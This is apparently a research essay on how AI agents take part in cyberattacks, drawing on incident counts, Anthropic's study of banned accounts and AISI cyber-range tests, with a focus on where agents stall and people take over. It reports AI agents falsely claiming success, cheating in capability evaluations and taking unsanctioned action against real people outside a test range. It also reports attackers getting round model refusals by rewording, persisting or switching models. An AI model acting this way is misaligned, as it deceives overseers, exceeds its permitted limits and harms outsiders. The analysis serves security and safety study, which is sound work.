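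The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by general-purpose AI in the real world. The 25 cases may not contradict this, because some may have come later and an attack can count as AI-run on the list without meeting the stricter "end-to-end" standard.

A single grade also hides differences within an operation. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker whose autonomous attacks failed at authentication while their manual attacks succeeded. If the manual attacks came later and were on the same systems, this would be one of the few publicly recorded cases of a human taking over from an agent, and the label "autonomous" would be very misleading.

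### Why the trend describes publications

The share of cases in which AI did some of the attack work has risen quickly.

| Year | Published cases | Cases in which AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column combines the AI-run and semi-autonomous cases. In his announcement, Miessler described both as "AI running the attack", which is too strong for the semi-autonomous ones. Even if all 25 AI-run cases took place in 2026, they would make up only 14% of that year's total.

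The site carries a warning that these are shares of published cases. A security firm may write up an attack because it is new or alarming, or because the firm sells a product that would have stopped it. An attack run by AI is more newsworthy than one in which someone asked a chatbot for help with a phishing email. The second kind has become so ordinary that many firms may no longer report it.

A change in what gets published could explain the whole increase since 2025. Suppose that in 2025 publishers were equally likely to report attacks in which AI did attack work and attacks in which it only assisted, but that by 2026 they were four times as likely to report the first kind. Correcting for this would reduce the 79 cases in which AI did attack work to about 20, against 98 in which it only assisted. The true share of cases in which AI did attack work would then be about 17%, almost the same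 as the year before.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the fourfold increase is real. The agents in Anthropic's September report and Google's November findings did things that no published case from 2024 describes. But the true increase could still be much larger or smaller than fourfold.

The mix of crimes also affects the share. Judging by their titles, all five cases from 2023 and ten of the 27 from 2024 involve deepfakes or cloned voices. In a typical fraud of this kind, AI supplies the face or voice and a person does the rest, so the case counts as assistance almost by definition. If network intrusions make up more of the later cases, the share could rise even if intrusions haven't become more autonomous. But the mix can't be the whole explanation, because the share for 2024 would still be zero excluding the deepfake and voice-cloning cases.

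A few publishers strongly influence the totals. Of the 289 cases, 201 have only one independent publisher, and another 31 are known only through an incident database. All five cases dated to February 2024 involve groups that used ChatGPT, so a single disclosure could account for nearly a fifth of that year's total. The totals also keep changing. Miessler's announcement gave 286 cases, three fewer than the site, with the difference entirely in the 2026 figures.

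Incident databases have similar weaknesses. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, used several databases built from news reports, and it cautions that its results cover only what the media could see. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* adds that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative.

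Even for ordinary cyberattacks, some counts have risen while others have fallen. In *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, Stevenson (2026) found that by the end of September the US government had added more entries to its catalogue of exploited software flaws than in all of 2025. But a non-profit's count of data breaches in the first half of 2026 was about 10% lower than a year earlier. Experts told Stevenson that better detection, changing disclosure rules and incomplete records made it impossible to calculate a definitive increase.

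### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study depends less on what publishers find interesting, because Guru and colleagues worked from the company's own records. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. The researchers selected this subset of the accounts banned in that period because it had enough detail to match to ATT&CK. That selection probably favours attackers who did a lot of work with Claude over those who asked only a few questions.

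For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched these to ATT&CK. The results covered 482 techniques. If a summary left out a failed attempt, that attempt could not appear in the dataset.

Most of the attackers used AI to prepare. About 67% (560 accounts) used it to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise malicious files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which used 11 months of Anthropic's data, found that AI-assisted malware work mostly involved well-known techniques. Less than 2.5% of it involved techniques that had no more than one known example in existing malware.

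The 6.5% doesn't measure the share of attackers whose AI could handle lateral movement. The other 778 may have done that stage by hand, used another company's model, failed to get into a network, or never tried. Some may have been banned before they reached that stage, since a ban ends an account's record.

Over the year, attackers used AI more for work inside networks. Use of AI to identify accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the study, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%. In principle, this means the company can see more of the later stages, where an agent has to respond to an unfamiliar network.

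### Orchestration and skill

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat the attacker posed, including their intent and skill, up to 35 for how far the model and the means of access could enable harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. They added the three components instead of multiplying them so that a case with no known victim could still score above zero. The score therefore helps identify which cases deserve attention, but doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

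The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. The correlation between the two was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other parts. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. That number also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

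GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used and fewer than several low-risk attackers used. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out for its orchestration, the use of software that lets an agent link the stages of an attack and choose its next step. People still directed the final download of stolen data to the attackers' machine, which Anthropic's 2025 account had left unclear.

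Anthropic calls this kind of software the "more durable differentiator" between attackers. Using AI inside a victim's network is also associated with higher risk, but it is becoming a less useful sign of it as more ordinary attackers do the same.

The argument is plausible, but the study tested it much less thoroughly than it tested skill. ATT&CK had no identifier for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts in the same way, and they report no correlation between orchestration and risk. Their detailed evidence comes from one extreme case, GTG-1002. It can show that counting techniques misses something important, but not how well orchestration would predict risk among the other 831 accounts.

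Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools. That grade may be a poor measure of what the person could do after the agent had stalled, which is the skill that matters when a human takes over. An expert who leaves the details to an agent may write short, plain prompts, and a novice with a capable agent may leave a record full of advanced tools.

### What neither collection counts

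Neither collection provides counts of how often agents stalled, what stopped them, who resumed the work, how long that took, or whether it succeeded. A researcher studying handoffs would want to know these things for each attempt.

The autonomy grades on the public list can't be used as a record of stalls, because "semi-autonomous" could cover both cases where a human had to approve the agent's steps and cases where a human took over the work. Anthropic's technique counts can't be used this way either, because a technique can appear in an account's record whether or not it worked.

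If the cause of a handoff isn't recorded, researchers can't tell a model's refusal from a missing password or a patched system, although each requires something different from the operator. They also need to know whether a person or another model resumed the work. Crediting the BOSSAI operator with work that replacement models did, for example, would lead them to overestimate that person's skill.

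Neither collection records time precisely enough to show how long a person worked after an agent stalled. The public list gives only the month of each case, and the study of banned accounts compares two halves of a year. It is also hard to tell which attempts succeeded, because Anthropic's risk score combines actual and potential consequences.

Abandoned attempts are the hardest to count because they often leave nothing to publish. Suppose 100 attackers each give an agent one task, and nobody reports the attempts the attackers abandon. A count of reported cases would then omit all of those attempts.

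| | All attempts | Reported attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes without a stall | 40 | 40 |
| Takeover | 12 | 12 |
| Redirection | 18 | 18 |
| Abandonment | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |
| Takeovers as a share of stalls | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Attempts without a stall | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |

In half of the cases where an agent gets stuck, nobody continues the attempt. Leaving out these abandoned attempts doubles the apparent rate of human takeover and would lead a reader to overestimate how often operators have the skill and patience to continue. It also makes the agents look better, because they failed in every omitted case.

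Other errors can hide this one. If investigators credit six of the 12 takeovers to the agents, the reported takeover rate falls to 6 of 24 stalls, or 25%. That is close to the true rate only because the two errors partly cancel out. The agents also now appear to finish 66% of their tasks without help.

Better detection could also create a false trend. If investigators missed every abandoned attempt one year and found them all the next, the apparent takeover rate would fall from 40% to 20%, even though the agents and their users had behaved the same way in both years.

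## Where agents stop in controlled tests

Controlled tests can record every attempt, including failures that nobody continued, which reports of real attacks tend to leave out. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. Agents' results improved so quickly in 2026 that a widely cited February account of what they could not do was partly out of date by the end of April.

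### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a closed, simulated computer network that resembles a real one. Testers give an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work over many steps, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. If the agent stalls, its progress ends because nobody is there to take over. A range can therefore show how far an agent gets alone, but not whether an operator could have finished the job.

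AISI's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, single puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, AISI favoured tests that could run automatically, partly because it often had only a short time with a model before its release. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while an agent carrying out an intrusion has to link dozens of steps across several machines and use what it learned at one step much later.

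AISI scores a range by counting the steps an agent completes, then plots the average against the agent's token use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average doesn't show where individual runs stopped. If an agent averages 16 steps out of 32, every run may have stopped halfway, or half the runs may have finished while the rest never got started. Stopping halfway every time would suggest that one obstacle reliably stops the agent, while a split between finished and unstarted runs would suggest a less predictable cause.

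### The view at the start of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that AI could help with many stages of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long one without people. In the research behind the report, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of their operation's state, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person intervened, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that AI's largest role at the time was scaling up attack preparation.

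These failures have more to do with difficulty staying coherent over a long task than with a lack of hacking knowledge. Some don't look like stalls, because the agent keeps issuing commands that are irrelevant to the task. A measure of autonomy that counts commands would give such an agent a high score.

*CyScenarioBench*, by the security testing company Irregular, introduces a test built from complete attack scenarios and reports a similar pattern. Models often did well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they had caused themselves.

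### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished.

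The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the 32 in a complete run. This estimate comes from the average across all ten runs, which implies a total of about 220 steps, 96 of them from the three complete runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range later that month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it did so in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 in May, a difference too small to matter. The AISI post also covered a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the first version and finished a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

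| Range | Model | Runs completed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
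| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

A small gain in reliability at each step makes a large difference over a long sequence. If an agent has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps and one failure ends the run, it finishes about 30% of its runs with a 96.3% chance per step and about 60% with a 98.4% chance. These aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can often retry them, but they show how an agent can look nearly perfect on single puzzles and still fail most of its runs on a range.

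The largest change came with Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges had planted a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none and had stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range without human help in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

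The models received only a goal and administrative control of the simulated company's research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

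Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even so, this is much more reliable than April's three in ten, on a range that AISI considers significantly harder.

AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned across systems, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that kept losing track of its state could hardly combine what it had learned across systems, and one that couldn't recover from simple errors would struggle to build or repair tools. The February description of these failures still fits many weaker models, but it no longer fits the best ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's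 view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on completed Zero Energy runs is partly due to the test itself, since the model failed more often on another company's scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also gave both models challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite".

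### Where the weaker runs ended

AISI's published results give more detail on how far the runs got than on what stopped them. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Similarly, the agent's attempt at Monterrey's water utility ended at a login page before it reached any industrial system.

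Step counts from different ranges aren't comparable. Cooling Tower has seven steps and The Last Ones has 32, yet no model finished Cooling Tower until after one had finished The Last Ones.

A test by the US defence contractor Booz Allen breaks results down by stage, though more roughly. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the company tried 18 models on a network. Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee credential, and it was the only model to succeed without one. Three others also took full control, presumably with the credential, and four more moved between machines. The other ten apparently stopped before moving beyond their first foothold. Most of the models, then, had trouble getting in without a credential and spreading inside the network.

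However, where an agent stops can depend on the whole system, not just the model. When Booz Allen paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th, with additional software, the ranking changed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". It also urges the United States to invest faster in AI for cyber offence and defence, an area in which the company has a commercial interest. But its conclusion about testing fits the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers' own framework linked the stages of the attack.

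An agent has stalled if its run ends because it has no useful ideas left, but not if it uses up its tokens while still making progress. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of its seven failed runs might have finished with a higher limit. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

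### What ranges leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is probably an active defender. The Last Ones had no defensive tools and nobody watching, so agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate and respond. A median run of 15.4 hours would have given such a team plenty of time to do both.

Even a small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of 32 steps, an agent that never made a technical mistake would finish only about 19% of its attacks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company was promoting its own defensive software, so the figures may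 favour it, but one would expect such a defender to reduce attackers' success.

A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for poorly protected organisations like those in the FortiGate campaign, but it is much easier than a real attack on a bank with a security team on duty all night.

Getting caught has no consequences in a test range, so the agent can try everything, and there is one less reason to involve a human. A test can therefore show that an approval gate was technically unnecessary, but not that a sensible attacker would do without one.

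Identity checks are harder to classify. Zero Energy had single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for administrators, but no cloud identity services and no real users. AISI acknowledged that most organisations now rely on such services. In a real company, an agent might have to get past a check that depends on an employee's phone, but it could also take advantage of employees' mistakes or stolen cloud accounts. Zero Energy had nothing like the access tokens that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole. I expect the missing identity checks to make the test overstate how well agents would do against careful organisations, but to matter much less against careless ones, where the test might even understate it.

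Ranges are also easier because the goals are clear. The agent is told exactly what to obtain, and the testers can check whether it has done so. Criminals and spies often don't know in advance what a network contains, so someone has to decide which files are worth taking and when to stop. In the 2025 campaign, people made those decisions and also had to check the agent's claims. On a range, the scoring does that checking, so a false claim of success earns no credit but takes up no one's time.

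Ranges also often begin after the first break-in. AISI says the agent already has initial access in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In Zero Energy, a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The next version will test outside and inside starts separately. For now, the results are weaker evidence about attacks that an agent runs from the beginning than about campaigns like the one in Mexico, where the attackers sometimes broke in by hand and then told the agent to go further.

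AISI also switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards. This is reasonable when testing what a model can do, but it removes refusals, which are one of the few well-documented causes of stalls in real campaigns, as in the BOSSAI case.

Finally, an agent can reach the goal in a way the test designers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless evaluators examine the record of a run, they could mistake a shortcut that exists only in the test for skill at intrusion.

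### How tests can understate an agent

Some features of the tests work against the agent, most clearly the token budget. AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter puzzles so that it can compare models over several years. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest puzzles, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt, so the limit had caused its earlier failures on that puzzle.

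An attacker can spend more than a tester and can also try again. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs would succeed at least once in five independent runs about 83% of the time. On a real network the runs wouldn't be independent, since a failed attempt might alert the victim, or the next attempt might fail for the same reason. But an attacker with many possible targets can accept a success rate that looks poor in test results.

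AISI also runs its agents with fairly simple software, and it expects that better software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for this simulated network, but agents could do worse against a defended company.

Unlike real attackers, the models had no internet access on Zero Energy. AISI had allowed internet access in earlier tests to match what a human attacker could use. Then, in 10 of 122 runs in July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the range. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

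That incident also shows that a failed run may be the tester's fault. In some of the 122 runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Testers would score such a run as a failure, even though no intended obstacle had stopped the agent. Some agents kept going and looked for a way through outside the test. In the most serious case, a software maintainer stopped the agent's plan by refusing to approve its malicious code. Since most ranges contain no such people, testers would rarely see this kind of obstacle.

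There is some evidence that the skills carry over to real systems. In July AISI published an exercise in which its engineers used several models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. One model found a five-step route from an ordinary account to other users' data, at a cost of less than £150. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so these cases confirm that agents can leave a simulation and find easy targets but provide less evidence about hard ones.

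### Weaker models and easier targets in the field

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) treat the April range results, the 2025 espionage campaign and the Mexican case as signs of the same trend. They note AISI's caution that the tests showed success only against small, weakly defended networks. By December the best models had gone well beyond that, but most publicly documented attackers weren't using those models, and few were attacking hardened networks.

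Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy seems to have played little part in these attacks.

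Success rates in the field are not directly comparable with the 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, where each run was a long attack on one network. UAT-10147 succeeded on only 24 of 13,028 machines of one type, but it was looking for the few on which an old flaw still worked. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, giving each of those machines as much attention as a Zero Energy run would cost about $2.2 million. An attacker therefore has good reason to let an agent give up on most targets quickly, even if it could have broken into some of them with more effort. A stopping point in the field may reflect what the attacker was willing to spend, while a stopping point on a range with a generous budget is better evidence of what the agent could not do.

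The difference in models may not last long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because users can remove their safeguards. In July AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that this gap has broadly held. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges, although neither completed AISI's hardest range.

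If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, an open model would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This simple extrapolation could be too early, because the Astra models may lead open models by more than their predecessors did. Attackers would also need enough computing power to run such a model for hours at a time, and the BOSSAI operator did not have enough even for weaker models.

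## Which obstacles bring a person back

When an agent stalls in a real campaign, the operator has to decide what to do next, whereas on a test range the run ends. A missing password is a different problem for the operator from a refusal or a doubtful result.

### Forced and chosen handoffs

A handoff is forced if the agent could not have continued, and chosen if it could have but the operator wanted a say. Takeovers, redirections and abandonments all follow a stall, so they begin with a forced handoff. The operator then has to decide what to do next, but does not have to take over the work.

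Operators usually add approval gates by choice. They may plan a transfer by choice or out of necessity, because they may know in advance what the agent can't do. For example, the owners of the dating-app network hired gig workers for live video calls.

Published descriptions often leave unclear whether a person worked at the keyboard to fix what the agent got wrong or because they preferred to stay in control. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker in the Mexican campaign combined manual techniques with AI-assisted automation. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026), which summarises a Gambit study of three unrelated attackers, mentions "hands-on-keyboard command refinement".

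A person may step in because the agent can't do a step alone or because the attacker chooses to involve one. One way to tell which is to check whether another attacker's agent has done the same step alone. The 2025 espionage group GTG-1002 required human approval before a break-in, but GTG-50020 later ran attacks without it, so the approval was probably a choice. However, the later attacker may have had a better model or easier targets. And if nobody has automated a step, that may only mean that nobody wanted to.

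There are also fewer independent cases than reports. Anthropic describes more of these operations than anyone else, so many of the accounts come from the same observer even though the attackers differ. Press articles such as TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* repeat the original investigator's findings and add no new cases. Anthropic also found that ATT&CK had no identifier for "real-time pivot decisions", so analysts could not have found redirections by searching it.

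### Passwords and identity checks

Agents seem to have failed at logins in at least three unrelated campaigns. The attempt at Monterrey's water utility seems to have been abandoned, and we don't know how the BOSSAI operator responded to the failed logins at a fire agency's portal. Only in the OECD's case, where autonomous attacks failed and manual ones succeeded, may a person have taken over. Three cases with such uncertain endings don't show that people usually step in when an agent can't log in, or that they usually redirect it.

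The FortiGate campaign is better evidence for redirection, because the attacker moved on to easier targets. But the attacker's tools included scripts for scanning at scale, and a script can move to the next device after a failed login without human input. Many failed logins probably don't bring a person back, so they barely count as stalls.

A better model won't necessarily get past a strong password. In Monterrey, the agent understood the system well enough but didn't have the password. A better model might find a weakness elsewhere in the network, and fewer attacks would then depend on a login, but the login would be no easier to get through.

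Successful agents often didn't face this obstacle. Most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) began with previously compromised credentials. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks, the same three blind spots* describes an OpenAI test that became a real intrusion, with about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days without a person directing individual steps. The agent gained control of two groups of servers within a second of using one credential with excessive permissions. Cases like these show how fast an agent can act once it has a valid credential, but they are little evidence of how it would do without one.

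Second factors, such as a code sent to a phone, differ from other obstacles because they require something that is not on the network. The FortiGate firewalls had none, and a second factor would probably have stopped many of the attempts. But AWS doesn't describe the attacker reaching such a check and failing, and in none of the other campaigns did an agent ask its operator to deal with one.

Two-factor authentication can also fail. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that the AI-assisted exploit Google found in May 2026 involved bypassing a two-factor check. Google may have stopped that attack in time, so this is evidence only of an attempt. Still, a check that depends on a person's phone can have a flaw in the software that enforces it.

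Identity checks meant to require a person don't always bring the operator back, because software or a victim can sometimes complete them. Anthropic reports that in one of GTG-50020's fraud schemes, software completed identity verification while opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. In another, the victims completed the checks. The ShinyHunters affiliates also made scam phone calls to employees, but Anthropic doesn't say whether people or software spoke on the calls. How often these checks will bring an operator back therefore depends at least as much on how easily attackers can deceive people as on how capable their agents are.

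### Unfamiliar systems and strong defences

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI makes unique and obscure configurations "clear and exploitable", and that obscurity no longer protects a system. The FortiGate attacker's notes seem to contradict this, since the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan a model had written.

The dates don't explain the disagreement well. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the FortiGate campaign took place within that period, in January and February.

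A more likely explanation is that the attacker had to adapt in the FortiGate campaign, while the agents did so in the ShinyHunters intrusions. In the FortiGate campaign, a model wrote the plan and the attacker, whose technical ability AWS rated as low to medium, carried it out. The ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand their victims' systems either, but this mattered less because their agents examined each system, acted on it, saw the results, and kept going until the task was complete. In one intrusion, Claude helped an affiliate understand a software provider's developer interfaces, and the affiliate took data belonging to thousands of the provider's customers.

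Agents also corrected their own errors in Google's September case and on AISI's hardest range. Dragos found that Claude kept adding to its main attack program and fixing its failures throughout the Monterrey intrusion. Better models therefore seem more likely to remove unfamiliarity than any other obstacle, at least where the agent does the work itself.

An agent can understand a system and still be unable to exploit it. Claude recognised the Monterrey gateway within hours of the attacker getting into the office network, but could not break into it. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable, so they are unlikely to include many agents that understood a system but failed to exploit it.

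The FortiGate notes also record failures that had nothing to do with obscurity. AWS describes the failures as being against "hardened or non-standard targets", which combines two obstacles. A non-standard network is hard to understand, whereas a hardened one may have no usable weakness even if it is easy to understand.

Patching may stop fewer attacks in future because attackers seem to be using more flaws that software makers don't yet know about. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws in use by attackers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But that count covers all attackers and doesn't show how many of the flaws an AI model found.

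Attackers usually seem to respond to both obstacles by going elsewhere, as the FortiGate attacker did repeatedly. Trend Micro described similar dead ends in its study of the Mexican and Brazilian campaigns. Neither Trend Micro nor AWS reports a person stepping in and getting through.

### Doubtful results and choices of aim

Reports tend to use "human review" both for checking whether a stolen password works and for deciding which of a company's files are worth stealing. Better models should affect these tasks very differently, because the first is a question of fact and the second depends on what the operator wants.

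The best evidence that factual errors bring a person back is still the 2025 espionage campaign, where people had to check Claude's work because it falsely reported successes. Such a review is partly forced, even if the operator planned it, because an operator who can't rely on the agent's reports has little choice but to check them. We don't know what the group did after finding an error, so the case is evidence that people reviewed the agent's work, but not that they took it over.

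Like GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, GTG-10007 had automated some of the checking by 2026. According to Anthropic, it required its agents to supply evidence, and its workflow tested suspected flaws on laboratory copies of the product.

This kind of checking works for claims that can be tested quickly, such as whether a password is valid, but not for claims such as whether a document is secret. A second model may also make the same mistake as the first. Better models will probably make fewer false claims and catch more of the ones they make, so operators should need to review results less often. Some may keep reviewing them anyway.

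Choosing what to go after is less of an obstacle for agents than it first appears. People chose the targets in most of Anthropic's 2026 cases, but agents do a growing share of the sorting before or after that choice. GTG-10007's system summarised and scored the public material it collected, in the style of an intelligence report. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, the attackers in Gambit's study used AI to pick out valuable business information, among other tasks. One of them, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. The agents in these cases could evidently judge what a typical buyer or victim would value.

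The agents could not know what their operator wanted without being told. The BOSSAI agents skipped a military base as out of scope, although Acronis thought the operator might have wanted it. A better model may guess more accurately from a short instruction, but it can't find the operator's wishes in the victim's network.

Agents will probably keep handing target approval back to operators, though this may become much rarer. An operator can describe the kind of target they want once, with much the same effect as approving 50 targets one by one.

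### Refusals and bans

Refusals are among the best-documented stalls, because a model that declines a task usually leaves a written record. They force a handoff to a human. The model may be able to do the task, but its developer has trained it not to.

In three unrelated operations, people responded to an obstacle by changing their tools or their requests. The BOSSAI operator switched to local models, and the attackers in the Mexican campaign switched to ChatGPT. In a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and Anthropic reports that the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The operator continued the campaign but gave up the most dangerous request, so this case is closer to a redirection than a takeover.

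A refusal may also be temporary. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude first warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually complied. An analyst who read only as far as the warning would record a stall that the agent later ended by itself.

It is unclear whether a person took over the work when the attackers switched to ChatGPT. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that they wanted guidance on moving deeper into a network and organising stolen credentials. They may have followed that guidance by hand, or passed it to a new Claude session, in which case agents soon resumed the work.

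Greater capability does not by itself make a model refuse less, so whether refusals remain an obstacle depends on developers' decisions. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more advanced Fable and Mythos models in the period it studied, and noted that their safeguards greatly reduce what they will do for an attacker. It could also be that few attackers had access, or that Anthropic missed some activity. GTG-50020 tried hard to get access to an unreleased Claude model, so at least one criminal group wanted a stronger model than it had.

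How much a refusal hinders an attacker depends on what alternatives they have, and the BOSSAI operator's local models were a poor substitute. As open models catch up with commercial ones, refusals will probably hinder attackers less and bring people back into the work less often, even if developers make those refusals stricter.

Bans are far more common in the record than refusals, but we know much less about what follows them. A ban takes the agent away from all of the operator's tasks at once. The operator can then continue by hand, use another model or give up. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts doesn't cover what happened after the bans. OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders suggests that some people carry on, but it doesn't show how much work they do themselves in the meantime.

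### Controlling risk

GTG-1002's three approval points are the clearest recorded cases of operators choosing to have an agent hand work back. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that the agent was stuck at any of them, and each came before a step that could expose the group or commit it to a course of action. The operators probably wanted to control risk, though none has confirmed this.

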